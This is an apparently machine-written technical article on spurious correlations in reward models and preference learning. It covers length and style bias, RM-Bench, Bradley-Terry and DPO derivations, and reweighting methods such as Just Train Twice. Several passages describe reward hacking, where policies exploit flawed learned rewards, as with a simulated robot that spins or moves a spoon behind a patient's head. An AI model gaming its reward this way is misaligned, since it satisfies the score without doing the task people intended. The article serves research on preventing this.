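# Applying Spurious-Correlation Methods to Preference and Reward Learning

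## Spurious correlations in classifiers and in reward models

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A classifier that relies on one can score very well on test data that resembles the training data, but fail wherever the association no longer holds. Researchers have studied this problem for years in image and text classification and developed a range of methods to address it.

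Reward models have the same problem. A reward model is a neural network that gives each of a language model's responses a single score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. If people chose the longer response slightly more often, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. It can learn to reward formatting, a confident tone or flattery in the same way. Several groups have therefore applied methods from classification to reward models. How well these methods work depends on how closely a choice between two responses resembles an image label, and on what happens to the score when a language model learns to maximize it.

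### Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard illustration of a spurious correlation, a dataset called Waterbirds that combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds mostly against land. Crossing the label with the background gives four groups, one of which, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. The background is the spurious feature, and the bird itself is the core feature, which the answer should depend on.

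Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, picks the model f that minimizes the average loss ℓ over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each image has the same weight in this sum, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the terms. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way and got 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The lowest accuracy on any predefined group is called worst-group accuracy, and it is the usual measure of success in this field.

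Better tuning narrows the gap without closing it. The ERM baseline in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) scored 99.3% on landbirds on land, 96.3% on waterbirds on water, 73.3% on landbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. Its average was again 97.3%, because the average weights each group by its share of the training distribution.

The small number of exceptions explains only part of this. Sagawa and colleagues' network correctly classified every training image, including the 56 exceptions, and made errors only on new images. A network can do this by memorizing the exceptions and using the background for the rest. When the researchers regularized the network too strongly for it to fit every training image, ERM fit the exceptions poorly. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%.

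There are several types of remedy. Some methods train a biased model, then give extra weight to its error set, the training examples it gets wrong. If researchers know the spurious feature, they can reweight the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Product-of-experts methods train the main model together with a bias-only model, which captures the spurious feature so that the main model can learn the rest. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. Counterfactual augmentation adds examples in which the spurious feature changes but the label does not. Invariance penalties add a loss term that grows with the model's dependence on the feature.

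### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, a chosen one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The reward model r(x, y) is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write it as r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b, where h is the network's internal representation of prompt and response, w a vector of weights and b a constant. To get from scores to choices, developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

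P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices means minimizing the average over all pairs of the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The difference inside the brackets, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is the margin.

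This is binary logistic regression on the difference of two scores. The two responses of each pair can be put in random order, with a label c that is 1 if the chosen response comes first and 0 if it comes second. The input is the difference d = h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂). Logistic regression predicts c = 1 with probability σ(w·d), and its loss is −c log σ(w·d) − (1 − c) log σ(−w·d). Only the first term remains when c is 1, where the margin is w·d, and only the second when c is 0, where the margin is −w·d, so the loss is always −log σ(margin). The constant b cancels, as does anything the prompt alone adds to both scores. Training usually also changes the network that computes h, as it does for an image classifier.

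Methods for spurious correlations in classifiers are appealing for reward models because minimizing the average Bradley-Terry loss is also ERM. Whether the first response is longer corresponds to the background, and whether it is chosen corresponds to the bird's label. The four groups reduce to two, because swapping the order of the responses turns a pair whose first response is longer and chosen into one whose second response is longer and chosen. The two groups are bias-aligned pairs, in which the spurious feature points to the chosen response, and bias-conflicting pairs, in which it points to the rejected one. A method that needs only a loss per example, a set of errors or a division into groups will run on preference data with almost no code changes. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats reward hacking, in which a high reward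 comes from flaws in the reward model, as a case of the shortcut learning known from classifiers.

### How a policy uses the reward

A classifier's prediction is usually the end product. A reward model's score feeds into something else. In reinforcement learning, the language model under training, called the policy π, writes responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. The usual objective is to maximize

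E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally its own starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases optimization changes which responses come out, and this policy-induced distribution can drift far from the pairs on which the reward model learned.

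Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Under the objective above, a reward and its optimal policy determine each other up to a term that depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss makes Z(x) cancel and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)])

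In DPO, the implicit reward is β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. The loss has the same logistic form as a reward model's, so a method that reweights or regroups pairs applies as readily to DPO. The policy is also just as exposed to any bias in the pairs.

### Length in the data and in the reward

Length is the longest-documented spurious feature in preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the chosen response is the longer one in three open datasets. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions; 59.6% in Stack, where StackExchange upvotes determine the preferred answer; and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model generates the better and worse responses from different prompts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, still cite this range of 56 to 63% as evidence that the bias starts in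 the data.

The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on these datasets magnified the imbalance. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight responses and correlated score with length. The mean correlations were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, so the dataset with the mildest imbalance produced the strongest correlation. WebGPT's annotators preferred the longer response 55.7% of the time, which is about 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always preferring the longer response. That scale is not equivalent to a correlation, but the WebGPT model's scores clearly depended on length much more than the annotators' preferences did.

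Singhal and colleagues' training runs suggest a reason. They tracked each pair's margin over several epochs, and most margins stayed near zero, so the model was learning little from most of the data. When it was confident, it tended to prefer the longer response, including in the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes. A small set of easy pairs seems to have shaped the score. In this respect, the reward models resemble the strongly regularized bird classifier, which could not fit everything and learned what was easy, more than the one that memorized its exceptions.

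Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer can be better because it may hold more information, but their PPO results make this an unlikely explanation for the gain in reward on WebGPT. The mean WebGPT response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and when they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain remained. On Stack, 53% remained, so that reward model responded to something besides length.

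### RM-Bench

Measuring such a bias requires pairs of responses in which quality and style vary independently. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such pairs, and much of the evidence on debiasing uses it. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response that may differ only slightly. For chat, the researchers inserted a factual error into a correct answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions from one model and used reference answers and unit tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. Every response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each style of the correct response with each style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which are divided into three splits.

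| | Incorrect response: concise | Incorrect response: detailed | Incorrect response: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct response: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct response: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct response: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style cues favour the correct response on Easy, are equal on Normal and favour the incorrect response on Hard. In the most lopsided chat comparisons, the correct answer has about 40 tokens and the wrong one nearly 490. In the terms used above, Easy comparisons are bias-aligned, Hard ones are bias-conflicting, and Hard accuracy corresponds to worst-group accuracy. A reward model that scored only style would get 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and chance on Normal, while one that scored only substance would do equally well on all three. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy therefore measures dependence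 on style, and Normal accuracy measures the ability to spot the error.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict policy performance. Across four reward models and the policies trained from them with PPO, the scores had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tasks. For RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, the correlation was 0.21. With only four reward models, this is weak support. They also used the same four preference datasets to compare DPO models with ordinary reward models. Scored by their implicit reward, the DPO models averaged between 57.5% and 62.1%, slightly higher than the ordinary reward models on every dataset.

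The top model of 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% but got 46.6% on Hard, which is worse than chance. Many of the reward models researchers use in 2026 are little better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists overall scores for 21 models, 20 of them between 64% and 75%. Before any correction, the five models in the *BiasReducer* experiments average 52.5% on Hard, and a Gemma-based model in *SteerRM* (2026) scores 39.1%.

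The exception is a family of models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which have at most 8 billion parameters. They were trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models together selected from 40 million. The strongest version was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels flipped.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | Liu and colleagues, *RM-Bench* |
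| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | Liu and colleagues, *RM-Bench* |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | Wang and colleagues, *Patterning in Practice* |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
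| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

So enough curated data can nearly remove the bias that RM-Bench measures, but the choice of network also matters. Training on the same 26 million pairs gave 86.5% on Hard with a Llama network and 70.1% with a Qwen network of the same size. RM-Bench also covers only some conflicts between style and preference. When Liu and colleagues tested the family's 1.7-billion-parameter model for *BiasReducer*, it scored 60.0% on Hard but 22.9% on a style-conflict set they built from human votes.

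Generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict, do well in some domains but not in others. A 7-billion-parameter model in *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) averages 81.3% across safety, mathematics and code, but only about 61% on code. These figures pool the three splits, so the low code score may reflect trouble finding bugs as much as any influence of style.

Scores for the same model can differ widely between papers. InternLM2-7B scored 45.1% on Hard in the original *RM-Bench* results and 58.3% in *BiasReducer*. RM-Mistral-7B scored 34.9% and 44.6%, respectively. These differences are as large as the gains from many debiasing methods, so a gain is meaningful only when measured against a baseline from the same paper.

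A reward model can also err in the opposite direction, by penalizing long or formatted responses. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct does better on Hard than on Easy, which is the pattern this bias would produce. *One Bias After Another* (2026) documents the same reversal in newer models, using school mathematics problems whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. An older reward model favoured the padded answers, while state-of-the-art ones sometimes penalized them. High accuracy on Hard therefore shows that a reward model has stopped using style only if its accuracy on Easy is also high.

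## What counts as spurious when the label is a comparison

RM-Bench can separate style from substance because it specifies in advance which response is correct and which differences are only stylistic. Ordinary preference data don't include this information. In Waterbirds, the label describes the bird, and the background is clearly separate from it. A preference label only records which of two responses someone picked, and they may have picked it for its quality, its length or both.

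### Differences between responses

Let φ(x, y) be a list of numbers describing a response y to a prompt x, such as its word count, its number of bullet points and its number of correct claims. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the margin depends only on the difference

Δφ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻).

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a feature of the prompt alone has the same value for both and cannot predict which one is preferred. A dataset may have far better answers to cooking questions than to legal ones, but its pairs do not train a reward model to score cooking answers higher. In image classification, by contrast, any property of the image can predict the label.

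The prompt still matters in combination with the response. For example, whether a response flatters the user depends on what the user has said. A reward model can also learn to favour long answers to requests for advice and short answers to arithmetic questions. The feature here is length multiplied by an indicator for the type of prompt, and it does not cancel when the two responses are compared. Because the bias runs in opposite directions for the two types of prompt, it can vanish from an average over the whole dataset.

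A feature is therefore spurious in a set of preference pairs if the difference in that feature between the two responses predicts which one people chose, but changing it while holding all core features fixed would not make a response better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) makes the second half of this definition a formal assumption that changing the spurious features leaves preferences unchanged as long as the core features stay the same.

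### Two groups instead of four

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counts how often the chosen and the rejected response had features such as list formatting or jargon in 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train several reward models. The counts for each feature form a table with four cells.

| | Rejected response has the feature | Rejected response lacks it |
|---|---|---|
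| **Chosen response has the feature** | No difference | Bias-aligned |
| **Chosen response lacks it** | Bias-conflicting | No difference |

The table resembles the four groups of Waterbirds, but only two of its cells, the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs, show whether people chose responses with the feature. When only one response was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

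In Waterbirds, the frequency of each bird and of each background can vary separately. With pairs, if the responses are put in random order, the first response is the chosen one half the time and, when the lengths differ, the longer one half the time. A single number, the share of bias-aligned pairs among those that differ in length, then fully describes the relation between the label and length.

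Exceptions are also much more common than in Waterbirds. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, the shorter response is chosen in roughly 37 to 44% of pairs. These datasets therefore have a mild imbalance throughout, rather than the tiny group of exceptions that some methods are designed to handle.

Pairs whose responses don't differ in the spurious feature have no counterpart among the bird images, which always have some background. In a linear reward model, these pairs add nothing to the gradient for the spurious feature's weight, though they can still help the model learn core features. Such pairs are rare when the feature is length, because two responses nearly always differ by at least a few words. Sorting pairs by which response is longer treats a gap of two words like a gap of 400, so researchers have to choose a threshold or work with the difference itself.

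Each feature also has its own two groups, so a pair can be bias-aligned for length and bias-conflicting for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features. With three possibilities for each, a pair can fall into any of 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

### A longer answer that is more complete

Suppose a user asks which documents a visa application needs, and the correct list has five items. One response names all five in 150 words, and another names three in 90. The first is better, and it is longer because it is complete. Padding the second response to 150 words without adding a document would not improve it, so length passes the test for a spurious feature. The reverse experiment works only up to a point, because shortening the complete response far enough means removing a document from the list.

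Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a definition that shows how much the verdict depends on the other features under consideration. They start from a true reward R, a list of features φ₁, …, φ_K and an audit distribution μ, the prompts and responses on which somebody measures the bias. In substance, feature φᵢ is spurious if

E_μ[R | x, φ₁, …, φ_K] = E_μ[R | x, all φⱼ with j ≠ i].

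A feature φᵢ is spurious if it carries no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. If the feature list includes the number of correct documents, length adds no information and is spurious. If the list omits that number, length is a proxy for completeness and predicts the reward, so it counts as "structurally relevant" under the definition, even though the responses are the same. The classification can also change with the audit distribution, for instance if most long answers are padded.

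Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition will often classify a partly informative feature, such as length, as relevant. A finer definition would divide the difference in length into words that describe the extra documents and words that add no information, and call only the second part spurious. Making that division requires information beyond the pairs, such as edited responses, reliable quality labels or an assumption about what stays constant across distributions. Most published corrections instead act on the whole feature. This does no harm if the reward model can detect completeness independently of length. If the model relies on length alone to detect completeness, the correction removes a legitimate preference for complete responses along with the bias.

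### When annotators like the feature

A person who labels a photograph "waterbird" does so because of the bird, but a person who picks a response may do so because it is long. In Moya and colleagues' account, a feature can influence annotators and still be spurious, because it should not determine how the policy behaves. They also assume that preferences stay unchanged, which fits this account only if "preference" means a sound judgement of which response is better, rather than whatever the annotator picked.

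Bharadwaj and colleagues measured which responses people prefer when one feature changes and little else does. They used a language model to rewrite responses so that each had more of one feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They also put the other response in each pair through the rewriting process, to keep traces of rewriting from affecting the comparison. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority judgments with the scores from four reward models.

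For structure, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of pairs, so people shared much of the models' preference for lists. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed in more than half of pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

Jargon is the clearest case of a spurious feature here. In the training data, annotators chose the response with jargon slightly more often, but in the controlled pairs people favoured it much less than the reward models did. The annotators were probably responding to something else that accompanies jargon in ordinary responses. List formatting is harder to classify. It may be a core feature if the goal is text that people find easy to read, in which case a reward model is right to favour it, but it is spurious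 if the goal is accuracy. The developer has to decide which goal applies, because the labels record only the annotators' choices.

A taste that most annotators share, such as a liking for length, also differs from random error because it does not average out with enough pairs, as random error does. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for annotators sometimes picking the worse response, most often when the two are close. Random errors cause a different problem for methods that rely on an error set, because mislabelled pairs end up in it.

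### Two ways a spurious feature gains weight

Moya and colleagues work out how a spurious feature gains weight in DPO when the policy is log-linear, meaning that π(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)) for a weight vector θ. They split the features into core and spurious ones, φ = [φ_c; φ_s], and the weights into θ_c and θ_s. If w is the change in θ from the reference model, the margin is βw·Δφ. Setting β to 1 and the reference weights to zero gives an ordinary linear reward model, so the analysis covers that case too.

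Two statistics of the training pairs determine the result. One is the mean difference between chosen and rejected responses, μ = E[Δφ]. The other is the matrix of second moments, S = E[ΔφΔφᵀ], whose entry S_cs is large when core and spurious differences tend to go together. For small margins the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, with an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1. The gradient of the average loss is then approximately

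−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Sw.

It is zero when Sw = (2/β)μ. With one core feature and one spurious feature, solving these two equations gives the spurious weight

w_s = (2/β) · (S_cc μ_s − S_cs μ_c) / (S_cc S_ss − S_cs²).

The μ_s term is the mean spurious bias, meaning that chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average. The S_cs term is what Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, in which the core feature's predictive power affects the spurious weight because the two features are correlated. They prove that if either μ_s or S_cs is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero too, meaning always except when the two terms cancel exactly.

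That exception includes a standard case. Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and respond only to core features, with true weights θ†. For small margins, μ is then ½Sθ†, and with β = 1 the solution is w = θ†. The spurious weight is therefore zero, however strongly the feature correlates with quality. More generally, if a logistic regression model includes everything the labels depend on, a merely correlated feature gets no weight with enough data. A lasting bias therefore needs another cause, such as biased annotators or a core feature that the model cannot detect.

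### A worked example

Take 1,000 pairs in which one response is correct and the other is not, and one is longer than the other. The correct response is the longer one in 700 pairs. The core difference is +1 if the annotator chose the correct response and −1 otherwise, and the length difference is +1 if the annotator chose the longer one and −1 otherwise. Then S_cc = S_ss = 1 and S_cs = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. These values are the same whatever the annotators choose, because choosing the other response flips both signs. With β = 1, the weights are

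w_c = 2(μ_c − 0.4μ_s)/0.84 and w_s = 2(μ_s − 0.4μ_c)/0.84.

Suppose annotators choose the correct response 80% of the time, whatever its length. Of the 1,000 pairs, the chosen response is then correct and longer in 560, correct and shorter in 240, incorrect and shorter in 140, and incorrect and longer in 60. So μ_c = 0.60 and μ_s = 0.24, which gives w_s = 2(0.24 − 0.24)/0.84 = 0. Annotators chose the longer response 62% of the time, close to the highest rate in Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, yet the reward has no length bias.

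Suppose annotators also prefer longer responses, and choose the correct response 90% of the time when it is longer but 60% when it is shorter. Then μ_c = 0.62 and μ_s = 0.50, and the weights are 1.0 for correctness and 0.6 for length. The table shows two more cases.

| Case | Correct response chosen when it is longer / shorter | Longer response chosen | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
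| Annotators judge correctness only | 80% / 80% | 62% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Annotators also like length | 90% / 60% | 75% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Annotators also dislike length | 65% / 85% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Annotators judge correctness only, but the model cannot detect it | 80% / 80% | 62% | – | 0.48 |

Fitting the logistic regression exactly, without the straight-line approximation, changes the size of these weights but not their signs.

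The rate at which people choose the longer response is therefore a poor measure of bias. A 62% rate can occur without any bias, and a 50% rate can occur with a bias against length. At 50%, μ_s is zero and only the leakage term remains. That term is negative, so a positive correlation between length and quality lowers the spurious weight.

The last row is perhaps the most relevant to language models. The annotators are impartial, but the reward model cannot distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones, so length is the best predictor available to it. Real reward models often have this limitation to some degree. On RM-Bench, many miss a quarter or more of the errors when style is equal.

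Stopping training early can also leave a bias. The first gradient step is proportional to μ, so the length weight initially grows by 0.24 for every 0.60 that the correctness weight grows, even when annotators are impartial. It returns to zero only with further training. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, where labels depended only on core features, the spurious weights rose above the values the formula predicts, then slowly fell, but were still too large after 15,000 steps.

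### More data from the same distribution

If the best fit to the training distribution gives length a weight of 0.6, adding a million more pairs from the same annotators only makes the estimate of that 0.6 more precise. Moya and colleagues formalize this by splitting the shortfall at deployment into two terms. The estimation term comes from having only n training pairs, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a small effect of regularization. The shift term, which does not depend on n, is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best for deployment.

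The harm depends on how the feature behaves after training. If only the mean spurious difference changes, from μ_s to μ_s′, the average margin changes by βw_s(μ_s′ − μ_s). For the annotators who like length, the average margin in training is 1.0 × 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.92. If the relation between length and the better response reverses, so that μ_s′ = −0.50, the average margin falls to 0.32. If the mean doesn't change, the average margin stays the same and the bias goes unnoticed.

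Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network on features scrambled with a random nonlinear function. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. In another test, they used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better choice, while features such as building age and lobby size only correlated with it. Accuracy was 92% with the correlation intact, 74% without it and 64% with it reversed.

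The hotel result is weaker evidence for the theory than it may appear. The training correlation was 0.99, so the better hotel scored worse on the spurious features in very few pairs. The drop may be due as much to the scarcity of such pairs as to any effect that would persist with unlimited data.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of features. A neural network learns its own features, and with more data it can learn to recognize errors it used to miss, which would move it from the last row of the table towards the first. The theorem doesn't apply when the distribution changes, either. The 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 were carefully selected, and Moya and colleagues' own remedy, adding pairs of equally good responses, works by changing the distribution.

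### What preference data cannot identify

Even unlimited comparisons do not determine a unique reward. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels, and adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. These constants do not affect the policy, because they shift the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, but they make it impossible to compare a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 5 on another.

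The scale of the reward affects the policy. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still produce different policies. Pairwise accuracy misses this difference because it depends only on whether the preferred response in each pair scores higher.

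A more serious ambiguity arises when two features are perfectly correlated. If the correct response were longer in all 1,000 pairs of the example, the margin would depend only on the sum of the two weights. A reward based only on correctness (1, 0), one based only on length (0, 1) and one that increases with correctness but decreases with length (2, −1) would all have the same loss on any number of such pairs. Moya and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring S to be invertible. In practice, the reward a network learns depends on its architecture and training, and usually on which feature is easier to learn. The difference between these rewards becomes visible once a policy starts to write long, incorrect answers.

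The ambiguity remains even when the features vary independently. In the second row of the table, annotators liked length and the model gave it a weight of 0.6. Annotators with flawless judgement would produce the same labels if length really were worth that much. No algorithm that uses only the pairs can distinguish a bias toward length from a correct valuation of it. Every method for removing a spurious feature therefore has to use information from outside the pairs, such as the name of the feature, a guess about which features are easy to learn, or edited responses whose quality is known.

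### Causal confusion in simulated robots

The most systematic early experiments on this problem used simulated robots rather than language models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks as reward models on pairs of recorded movements, called trajectories. A known reward function supplied the labels, so they did not depend on annotators' taste. The researchers trained the models on 52,326 pairs and measured their accuracy on new ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

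| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies higher than the good ones. For reaching, the poor policies scored 45.0 and the good ones 3.4. Reinforcement learning had found behaviour that scored highly, so the fault was in the reward.

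The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training trajectories, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and spinning moved the joints far faster than anything in those trajectories. When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant inputs, performance improved greatly.

In the feeding task, the reward model used a core feature in the wrong form. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but nearly all training trajectories approached from the front. The reward model learned to minimize the signed difference in position, which matches distance in front of the face but keeps decreasing behind it, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help here. Sorting features into core and spurious would have missed this error, because position relative to the mouth is a core feature.

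*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such failures reward confusion and compares them with a failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right, so agents trained on the game could learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

Hiding a core feature had an even larger effect. When the reward model for feeding had no information about the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, with the robot bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. This failure is analogous to that of the reward model that has no way to detect correctness.

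Random label noise also harmed the learned policies, although in the linear theory it would average out with enough pairs. Tien and colleagues simulated annotators who chose according to Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better trajectory. The resulting reward models were at least as accurate on test pairs as those trained on perfect labels, but the policies trained with them performed far worse. Across the noise experiments, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

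## Upweighting the pairs a biased model gets wrong

Removing a spurious feature requires information from outside the preference pairs, but two methods from image classification need very little of it. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure both assume that a network learns the spurious feature more easily than the core feature. If so, a briefly trained or deliberately biased network will rely on the spurious feature, and its errors will mostly be bias-conflicting examples. Giving those examples more weight when training a second network should make that network rely less on the spurious feature, even if nobody has labelled the feature in the training data.

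Upweighting the pairs a biased model gets wrong is attractive for reward models because their biases are often hard to name in advance. But preference labels are much noisier than image labels, and a mislabelled pair can look like a model error, so this method can upweight mislabelled pairs too.

### Just Train Twice

The procedure that Liu and colleagues introduced in *Just Train Twice* has four steps:

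1. Train a first network with ERM for a limited number of steps, T.
2. Collect the error set E, the training examples that this network misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the data, counting each example in E λ times.
4. Repeat with other values of T, λ and the usual training settings, and keep the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels.

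The second network minimizes

λ Σ_{i∈E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i∉E} ℓᵢ,

which is ERM when λ = 1. T has to be limited because a network that trains for long enough can fit every training example, and E would then be empty.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of demographic groups. Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, serves as a reference for what is achievable. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

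| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closes an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, which matches the shares of 75%, 81%, 48% and 95% in the table. The abstract by Liu and colleagues on the conference proceedings website gives 85% instead of this final figure, apparently from an earlier version. The method also lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

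The method is meant to upweight examples that conflict with the bias, but its error set also includes many that fit it. On Waterbirds, the set includes 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they make up only 19.1% of it. The researchers' figures imply that just over half of the set is waterbirds on water, which fit the bias. The first network probably misclassifies these because waterbirds of any kind are only 23% of the training images. Upweighting them raises worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 86.7%. When preference pairs are in random order, neither label is rare, so this part of the benefit would not carry over.

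The choice of individual examples in the set hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The method therefore works by changing the balance between groups, and a set with the wrong mix of groups would shift that balance in the wrong direction.

The small validation set is essential for choosing the settings. Choosing them by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below ERM. On Waterbirds, only 119 labelled images worked as well as the full validation set.

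### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train a biased and a debiased network at the same time. The biased one uses generalized cross-entropy,

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss −log p. For larger q, the gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples that the network already gets right count for more, and its early preferences grow stronger.

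The debiased network uses the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty,

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the ordinary losses of the biased and the debiased network on that example. If the biased network does much worse, W is close to 1. If it does much better, W is close to 0.

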